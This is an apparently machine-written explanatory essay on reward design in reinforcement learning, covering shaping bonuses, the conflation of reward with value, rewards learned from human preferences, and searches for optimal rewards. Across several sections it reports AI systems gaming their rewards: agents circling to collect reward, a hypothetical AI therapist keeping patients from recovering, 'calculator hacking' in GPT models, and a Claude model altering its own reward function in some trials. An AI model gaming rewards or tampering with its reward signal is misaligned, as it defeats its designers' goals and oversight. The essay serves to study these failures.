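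The choice of which behavior to reward can matter more than the size of the reward. The earlier reward of 1 for each step toward the lamp and −1 for each step away has neither problem, provided that only actual movement counts. A step away from the lamp gives −1 and the step back adds only 0.9 after discounting, so the robot loses reward on the round trip. Even at 20 per step, twice the reward for food, the best policy is to walk to the lamp and press the lever. But the robot would also press an empty lever, because each press returns it to the start, where it can collect the walking reward again. The scheme works here only because the presses that let the robot collect more reward for walking also happen to produce food.

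A designer who wants a large light bonus can give it as a potential-based reward or fade it out once the robot has found the lever. The designer can also raise the food reward in proportion to the bonus, because the limit depends only on the ratio of b to R.

### Riding in circles

In a well-known example of this problem, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent on a simulated bicycle, first to balance, and then to balance and ride to a goal. They used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate from the action the agent actually takes next, instead of the best one available. They point out that the second task is harder than it seems, because the agent has to solve two problems at once. Riding to the goal depends on balancing, the primitive behaviour here, in the same way that pressing the lever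 depends on phototaxis.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how one reward failed in the second task. The agent earned a reward for getting closer to the goal instead of for reaching it, so it learned to ride in circles, which let it collect the reward forever without finishing.

Riding in circles increases total reward only if the penalty for riding away is smaller than the reward for riding closer. The lamp robot can make the same mistake if its task ends with the first meal. Suppose it gets a reward of c for each step toward the lamp and no penalty for each step away. Under the lamp, pressing is worth 10, while stepping away and back forever is worth 4.74c. If c is more than 2.11, the robot therefore gets the most reward by never eating. In the original corridor, the same reward would do no harm, because pressing puts the robot ten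 steps from the lamp, and being rewarded for each step back is better than going back and forth.

Marklund and colleagues also mention a boat-racing game in which the agent was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles and kept hitting the same targets without completing a lap. A one-time reward for each target would have prevented this, as with the keys and pellets in Zhai and colleagues' experiments. It wouldn't have helped with the bicycle, where the agent was rewarded for movement rather than for reaching a particular place.

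### How little confusion is enough

In the corridor, a bonus of 1 is safe. In other tasks, almost any reward for a means can be too much, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example. They call what the designer wants for its own sake a terminal goal, and what the designer wants only because it leads to a terminal goal an instrumental goal.

The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. In each state it can move or stay. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent spends a long time there. When it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. Moving from there takes it to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M, and then it has to go back to the common state.

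Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step, without discounting. The value of a state is then how much more total reward the agent can expect from starting there, compared with collecting the average reward at every step. Here are the numbers for M = 100 and ε = 0.01, with the common state's value set to zero:

| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
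| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 |

The instrumental goal has the lowest reward but nearly the highest value, because the terminal goal is only one step away. The best policy always moves, for an average reward of 0.97. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

Suppose a designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, which is 5 here, because it is useful to reach. Staying there earns 5 per step. Moving on earns an average of only 1.03 per step, because the agent can't spend even 1% of its time at the terminal goal. An agent that maximises the designer's reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal, which is the worst possible policy.

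The designer's mistake is to treat value as if it were reward. Marklund and colleagues define this as conflation. A designer's reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V if it is a mixture of the two, apart from a change of scale and an added constant:

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

Here c is positive, and β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. Neither c nor k affects which policy is best.

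In the example with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to make staying at the instrumental goal the best policy under the designer's reward. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with a milder case, where M is 20, ε is 1/15, and β has to be about 0.13. They prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up with the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. How large and how small they must be depends on that minimum, so slight conflation isn't disastrous in every version of the example.

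They identify two properties that make a task sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

The corridor has both. The robot can eat at most once every eleven steps, but it can stay under the lamp indefinitely, and without a bonus it earns nothing there. If a designer mixed the corridor's rewards with the values of its squares in the same way, β would have to reach about 0.18 before staying under the lamp became the robot's best choice. The corridor is less sensitive than the three-state example because the walk back to the lamp is fairly short.

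Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real tasks, where a faulty reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. So the theorem explains how the failure happens, but designers can't use it to estimate how likely the failure is in a given task.

### Learning the reward from people's choices

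Even a careful designer can end up rewarding a means as if it were an end. Developers often train a program to infer the reward from people's choices, and Marklund and colleagues show that the usual way of doing this can produce the same error.

A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The program looks for rewards that explain these choices, on the assumption that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also consider what will probably happen after the clip ends. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for their health.

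Suppose a trainer compares two one-step clips of the lamp robot, both starting on the square next to the lamp. In one, the robot steps into the light, and in the other, it steps away. Neither clip shows any food, so the total reward is zero in both. But the trainer knows about the lever, and the lit square is worth 14.57 while the darker one is worth 11.80. If the trainer's choices follow the model that Marklund and colleagues use, the trainer picks the step into the light 94% of the time. The program doesn't account for the trainer's expectations, so it assigns the lit square a reward 2.77 higher than the darker one's.

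If the trainer makes enough comparisons of this kind across the corridor, the learned rewards will equal the values of the squares, plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove this for any task in which the clips show single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons link all the states. In the corridor, staying under the lamp would then be worth 145.7 and pressing 81.5. The same numbers would have done no harm if the trainer had used them as potentials instead of rewards.

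In the three-state example, rewards learned this way always lead to the worst policy, even without extreme numbers. With ε at 0.01, M only has to be slightly more than 1. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value. This error is smaller, but the example shows that a small share of value can be enough to produce the worst policy.

Some other misreadings of people's choices are safer in theory. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and colleagues on learned rewards that reflect an action's advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state. The best action then earns zero and any worse action earns less, so the best policy stays the best. But when the advantages were learned only approximately, agents trained on them did poorly in a set of tasks that ended after each run.

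The evidence from larger tasks comes from Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards in 2018. Marklund and colleagues reinterpret two of these agents' failures. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The game has both properties described above, since the agent can stand on the ladder indefinitely but can finish the level only once. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward without making the arrest.

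These examples fit the theory, but they don't measure how much of the learned reward was really value. In Private Eye, the agent also sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, which suggests the program had learned to reward near misses. Marklund and colleagues treat that as a separate error.

Marklund and colleagues also give two hypothetical examples. An AI therapist that treats obsessive handwashing might learn that it is good for a patient to resist washing for a minute, since human therapists begin with short periods. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. If a system's goal is to shut down, a reward for steps toward shutting down could give it a reason to stay on and keep taking them. A developer could fix either problem after noticing it, but they warn that the next means to the end might then cause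 the same problem.

### Reward as a goal or as a source of habits

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, thinks it is often wrong to say that an agent like the robot under the lamp wants the bonus. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent. For example, if a robot gets a reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever made it notice the rubbish and go toward it. The robot may then learn to seek out rubbish rather than reward.

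A contributor to the online discussion *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?* makes a similar point about animal training. A trainer rewards a dog for lifting its front paws slightly because this helps it learn to stand on its hind legs, not because the trainer cares about raised paws.

In Q-learning, the robot uses the reward to update its estimates, but it chooses actions using only the estimates. If the designer trains the robot with a bonus of 2, then switches off learning and removes the bonus, the robot will stay under the lamp forever.

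Critics reply that the estimates exist only to predict reward, so an agent that acts on them is pursuing reward in the sense that matters. Some agents also plan ahead, using a reward function to compare possible actions, and it is hard to deny that these agents are trying to get reward. Critics also expect training to strengthen a general tendency to seek reward, because such a tendency would help the agent in many situations. Defenders of the essay answer that training can only strengthen what the agent has already done, and that if the agent already has a habit that earns the reward, an extra desire for reward adds little.

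The two views differ on what happens when the designer withdraws an early reward. An agent that pursues reward should stop as soon as it knows the reward is gone, while a habit should continue until something weakens it. Here is what different kinds of agent would do if the designer cut the light bonus from 2 to 0. As in the earlier example, the robot can only stay or press, and its learning rate is 0.1.

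| Agent under the lamp | When it presses the lever |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead and knows the new rewards | At once |
| Q-learning, knows what the lever is worth | After 17 updates |
| Q-learning, has never pressed and makes no random moves | Never |
| Q-learning, with learning switched off | Never |
| Compares its attempts as GRPO does, and stays in all of them | Never |

The last agent keeps its habit because every attempt earns zero, so it has no basis for preferring one attempt over another. The Q-learning robot that has learned to use the lever falls between the two views. It keeps its old behaviour for a while, but without the reward, its value estimates and behaviour gradually change.

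Both views predict that a robot that has learned about the lever will keep walking to the lamp. Their predictions differ for behaviour that no longer leads to anything. If Turner is right, a short-lived bonus can be a good way to build a skill, but it can also leave a habit that outlasts the bonus.

In a later essay, Turner separates two things that people call reward hacking. In reward optimisation, an agent tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by changing the program that computes it. In specification gaming, the agent finds an unintended way to earn reward for the task. He says his 2022 essay was only about reward optimisation. By this distinction, the circling bicycle and the robot that stays under the lamp are examples of specification gaming, so the limits on the light bonus still apply whichever side is right.

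As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic, an AI company, tried to lead its Claude model step by step toward changing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This result counts against one kind of reward optimisation, but it doesn't show what the model was trying to do in the other trials. Turner himself says researchers have no reliable way to tell why a system took a particular action, since different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

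He has also dropped one of his original arguments. In 2022, he reasoned that a desire for reward would have to develop early in training, before an agent could know anything about reward. That argument still applies to the lamp robot, whose 44 estimates contain no concept of reward. But language models have already read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that explicit reasoning about reward had increased during part of its o3 model's reinforcement learning, although it is hard to tell from such reasoning whether reward is an end in itself or a means for the model.

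Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it. He proposes testing this by giving a system clear choices between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting more reward. He would change his mind if a system trained in the ordinary way chose the reward in more than 70% of cases, across many kinds of task, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

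### Goblins and calculators

Recent language models have also learned unwanted behaviour from rewards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe "calculator hacking" as a new form of reward hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes what appears to be the same behaviour in a list of deceptive behaviours, where it is called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

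The behaviour was rare but persistent. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 occurrences per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real service. This is a weak example of a reward for a means replacing the end, because the two names describe what the model did and not which reward taught it to do that.

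ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality provides an example with a clearer link to a reward for a means. Its training included a reward for playful style, which was supposed to make the personality more appealing. According to The Deep Feed (2026), a newsletter that summarised OpenAI's own analysis, the model developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Mentioning them was apparently an easy way to get the reward.

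Mentions of goblins and gremlins rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in those written with it. The Deep Feed explains this as a loop in which rewarded answers mentioned the creatures, some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate sample answers), and the model then learned to mention the creatures in its writing generally. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

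This fits Turner's view, because a model pursuing only the reward for playfulness would gain nothing by mentioning goblins where that reward didn't apply. But imitation of the sample answers could have spread the habit without any further reward, so the case doesn't show how far the reward alone would have spread it. It does show that removing a reward may not remove the habit it produced if the agent's earlier behaviour has become part of its training data.

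## What reward values a search finds

In the corridor, a formula gives the largest safe light bonus, but only because we know everything about the task. A designer who can't calculate the right rewards can search for them by training an agent on each of many sets of rewards and keeping the set whose agent does best. This also tests whether primitive behaviours deserve high rewards, since the search can set those rewards high, low or at zero.

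### Separating success from reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out a framework for such searches. The designer starts with a fixed measure of success, such as the number of meals an agent eats in its lifetime. The designer also chooses a learning rule, a range of environments, and a set of reward functions to try. A reward function is a rule that says what the agent earns in each situation. The best one is then:

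best reward function = the one whose agent has the highest average success over a lifetime, across the environments

The agent learns only from the rewards, not from the success measure. Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights on habituation and comparison in the same way.

The set includes a reward function that rewards only success, so the best function in the set can't do worse than that one. It can do better because success counts over the agent's whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning. For example, without random moves, the lamp robot rewarded only for food takes about 1,200 steps to eat its first eleven meals, then eats every eleven steps. With the earlier reward of 1 for each step toward the lamp and −1 for each step away, it eats its first meal after 44 steps on average, then also eats every eleven steps.

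| Lifetime in steps | Meals with a reward for food only | Meals with rewards for food and walking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 11 | 106 |
| 12,000 | 993 | 1,088 |
| 120,000 | 10,811 | 10,906 |

The walking reward adds 95 meals in every row. With it, the agent eats nearly ten times as much food in a short life but less than 1% more in a long one.

### A reward for water when only food counts

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the framework on a task in which one behaviour depends on another, as pressing the lever depends on phototaxis. A Q-learning agent ran for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its success was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry, and eating relieved its hunger for one step. Drinking didn't directly add to this count, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1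 at each step.

The locations of the food and water changed from one lifetime to the next, so the agent had to learn them afresh. The rewards depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Out of 3,240 reward functions, this one did best:

| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1.0 |
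| Fed and not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses 0.04 more per step when it is thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one had a penalty of this kind, but it had to be about the right size. With some larger penalties, the agent was thirsty much less often but spent too little time eating.

The search assigned a reward to the primitive behaviour, drinking, but it is still smaller than the reward for eating. A drink prevents thirst for ten steps on average, which avoids about 0.4 in penalties, while a meal earns at least 0.5.

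The step penalty also mattered. An agent that got a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise did very poorly, and worse than one that got a small negative reward whenever it was hungry. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, which negative rewards encourage by making the agent's starting estimates optimistic.

### A reward for opening boxes

In another experiment, which Singh and colleagues describe more fully in their 2010 paper, the food was in two boxes in different corners of the same grid. When the agent opened a closed box, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat at once or the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step, and a closed box always contained food.

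In one version, there was food throughout the agent's life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions in each version. Here are the best ones:

| Agent's condition | State of the boxes | Reward with food throughout | Reward with food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
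| Fed | One open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A box is half-open only immediately after the agent opens it, so the third and fourth rows reward opening. Opening boxes didn't count toward success, but among the states in which the agent was hungry, those with a half-open box had the highest rewards. In the second version, these rewards led the agent to practise opening boxes while they were still empty. When food appeared, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, whereas an agent rewarded only for food had to start learning then.

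The best rewards also led the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. This was usually the better strategy, because the walk took less than ten steps on average, while an open box took ten steps to close. Agents with a food-only reward mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't stop to eat, like a lamp robot whose light bonus is too large.

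As with water, the intermediate behaviour earned less than eating in both versions.

### Making up for what the agent lacks

An agent can learn the value of water or boxes from the reward for food, but Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argues that separate rewards for them compensate for the agent's limits. An agent with unlimited time, memory and foresight could be rewarded for success alone. A real agent may do better with other goals, and the best goals depend on its particular limits.

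Sorg's clearest example is about how long learning takes. A Q-learning agent lives on a grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to its success and eating a fish adds 1. To catch a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it. The agent can quickly learn to eat worms, but it needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish.

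Sorg searched for the best rewards for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps:

| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish | What the agent mostly eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Small and positive | None | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Large and positive | Large and negative | Worms |
| 26,000 or more | Large and negative | Large and positive | Fish |

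In the middle row, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it. The best reward function therefore penalises catching fish, the more valuable food, and gives the higher reward to eating worms, which is easier. In longer lives, the best reward function penalises eating worms because it distracts the agent from fishing.

Sorg also tried rewards proportional to success, with the best constant added to each. With these rewards, the agent fished only if its lifetime was 40,000 steps or more. An agent that explored more, by making more random moves, was more likely to eat the worm on the way, so the search favoured fish only at longer lifetimes.

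#### Limited foresight

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested foresight separately. The agent planned its moves with a model of the world that it built from experience. It had to reach a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and each time it ate one, a new worm appeared in a different corridor. The agent could always see the worm, but it could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, a reward for eating gave the agent no reason to prefer any direction.

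The researchers added a reward for actions that the agent hadn't taken recently in the same state:

added reward = weight × (1 − 1 / steps since the agent last took that action there)

With no planning, the agent moved at random and rewards made no difference. With eight steps of planning, it could always find the way to the worm, and a reward for eating was already the best. In between, the added reward helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

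Sorg's account predicts this result, which suggests that designers will need such rewards less as their agents improve. But the gain was also zero for the weakest agent, which couldn't plan toward any reward.

#### Limited memory

The same reward helped in a version where the agent could see the worm only when it was on the same square. The agent could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it didn't remember which corridors it had just checked. Singh and colleagues report how many worms it ate in 10,000 steps:

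| Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating did much worse than one that moved at random. Its model wrongly predicted food in places where the agent had found food before, so the agent usually got stuck.

Here the search gave exploration nearly seven times the weight of eating. This large weight mostly discourages the agent from repeating what it has just done. An action it last took 10 steps ago earns 0.89, and one it last took 40 steps ago earns 0.96. The difference of 0.07 is only half the reward for eating, so the higher weight doesn't mean that the agent preferred exploring to eating.

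Adding a potential couldn't have fixed this problem, because the agent was already following the best policy under its faulty model, and a potential wouldn't have changed which policy was best. A better memory helps more than either a potential or a searched reward. In longer runs by Sorg and colleagues, the agent with the searched reward ate a worm about every 13 steps, while an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate one about every 9.

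### Rewards that change over generations

In these searches, a program compares every reward function by the same score, whereas animals' innate rewards evolved without such a program. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation closer to how animals evolved. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and uses it to learn during its life. Whether the agent dies or reproduces depends on its own age and energy, so rewards that help the population grow should become more common.

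Bailey (2024), in *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment*, went further and let the agents' experience change the rewards they passed on. His simulated creatures eat plants, have offspring, and pick up coins. They start with a reward of 1 for each offspring and 0.3 for each coin, along with 0.3 times the mass of the food they eat. Each creature also inherits an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have collected by a given age. When a mother has offspring, the program does the following for each kind of reward:

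1. It compares the total she has collected with the total expected for her age.
2. If she has collected more, it raises both the reward and the expectation that her offspring inherits.
3. If she has collected less, it lowers both.

A mother who collects many coins has offspring with an even higher reward for coins, but selection keeps this reward from growing without limit. Coins are useless, and collecting them takes time away from eating and reproducing, so mothers who collect too many have fewer offspring and their rewards die out.

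Bailey tested this by steadily increasing the supply of coins, from 10 every ten seconds to more than 100. When the rewards were fixed, the creatures spent so much time on coins that the population died out. Letting the creatures keep learning made the population last about 50% longer, but it still died out, because they were learning to collect the same rewards. When the rewards could change, the population survived. The reward for a coin fell from 0.3 toward zero, and the creatures came to pick up only nearby coins.

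The rewards also adapted when Bailey changed what the coins did:

| Effect of a coin | Reward for a coin | Reward for eating |
|---|---|---|
| Adds energy and makes reproduction more likely | Rose from 0.3 to the maximum of 1 | Fell |
| Removes energy and makes reproduction less likely | Fell almost to zero | Rose |

The coin reward reached its maximum in about 4,000 seconds of simulated time when coins were strongly beneficial, and in about 8,000 when the benefit was weak. In another test, creatures that had never seen a coin started with a coin reward of 0.001. This reward rose to 1 when coins were beneficial and stayed near zero when they were useless.

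The reward for a useful behaviour rose as the creatures did more of it, because Bailey's program adjusts rewards to how useful a behaviour is. A designer who fades rewards would instead lower the reward as the agent learned the behaviour.

The results with coins are less secure than they look. The main experiment had only twelve runs across six conditions. When the creatures' bodies could evolve as well as their rewards, the population grew under the slower increase in coins but died out quickly under the faster one.

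### The cost of searching

A search can use far more experience than it saves. In the version of the box task with food throughout, testing 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments for 10,000 steps each takes 108 billion steps, and the researchers repeated this for several learning rates and exploration rates. A real robot taking one step per second would need about 3,400 years to complete 108 billion steps. Such a search makes sense only in a fast simulation or when many later agents can use the result.

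*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* evolves reward functions instead of testing every combination. It suggests that a search might be particularly useful when the agent has to cope with many environments, when the environment changes, or when the agent's lifetime is short. In a single unchanging task with plenty of time, a designer may as well use the extra steps to train the agent.

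There are faster methods than exhaustive search. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) record an agent's whole life and work backward from the last step. They calculate how a small change in each reward would have affected the agent's estimates, then its choices, then its success, and adjust the rewards accordingly. On the food-and-water task, this took minutes and just over 100 lifetimes, and the resulting rewards did almost as well as those from the exhaustive search.

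However, so did a hand-written reward function that ignored thirst and gave 1 for eating and −0.1 for everything else. Dabney and Barto used a different learning rule from Singh, Lewis and Barto, so the thirst penalty may have mattered less for their agent. Either way, a designer should try a simple step penalty before running a search.

Dabney and Barto also tested rewarding each state with its true value. In a small grid with three rooms, the agent found a loop of rewarding states and stayed there instead of going to the goal. It did no better than an agent with random negative rewards. When they used the same values as potentials, the agent did as well as it had with the rewards found by search. The looping matches Marklund and colleagues' warning about treating value as reward.

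### Rewards that fit only one agent

A reward function that makes up for one agent's weaknesses may be wrong for another. This is a form of overfitting, in which the result of a search fits the cases used so closely that it works badly elsewhere. Overfitting can be severe in the fishing task, where the best rewards for a life of 25,000 steps punish the agent for eating fish, and those for 26,000 steps punish it for eating worms. An agent given the rewards found for 25,000 steps would still be avoiding fish if it were left running for 50,000.

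The risk is the same when a designer adjusts rewards by hand and keeps whatever works, because that is also a search. Singh, Lewis and Barto guarded against overfitting to one layout by moving the food and water between lifetimes. A designer could also vary the length of the lifetime, the learning rate and even the learning rule. The rewards would then suit each agent a little less well but be safer to reuse.

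The designer also decides what can be rewarded, and the search can only find good values for those rewards. In the fishing task, rewards depended only on how hungry the agent was, so the search couldn't try a reward for picking up a worm, the obvious primitive behaviour. The researchers included a reward for actions not taken recently because they already suspected that the agent needed to explore.

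A search most needs a measure of success that the designer trusts. It picks whichever rewards score highest, so it will pick rewards that exploit a mistake in the measure. If the lamp robot's designer counted lever presses instead of meals, the search could favour a robot that presses an empty lever. Counting meals is easy in a corridor, but Bailey argues that an open environment, where agents face several challenges at once and new ones keep appearing, may have no single correct measure.

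Bailey's own method relies on survival instead of an explicit score, but he still had to choose the starting rewards, the behaviours that could earn them, and a fixed penalty for pain. Survival is also a poor substitute for a designer's goal, because a population of robots could keep itself going without doing anything useful.
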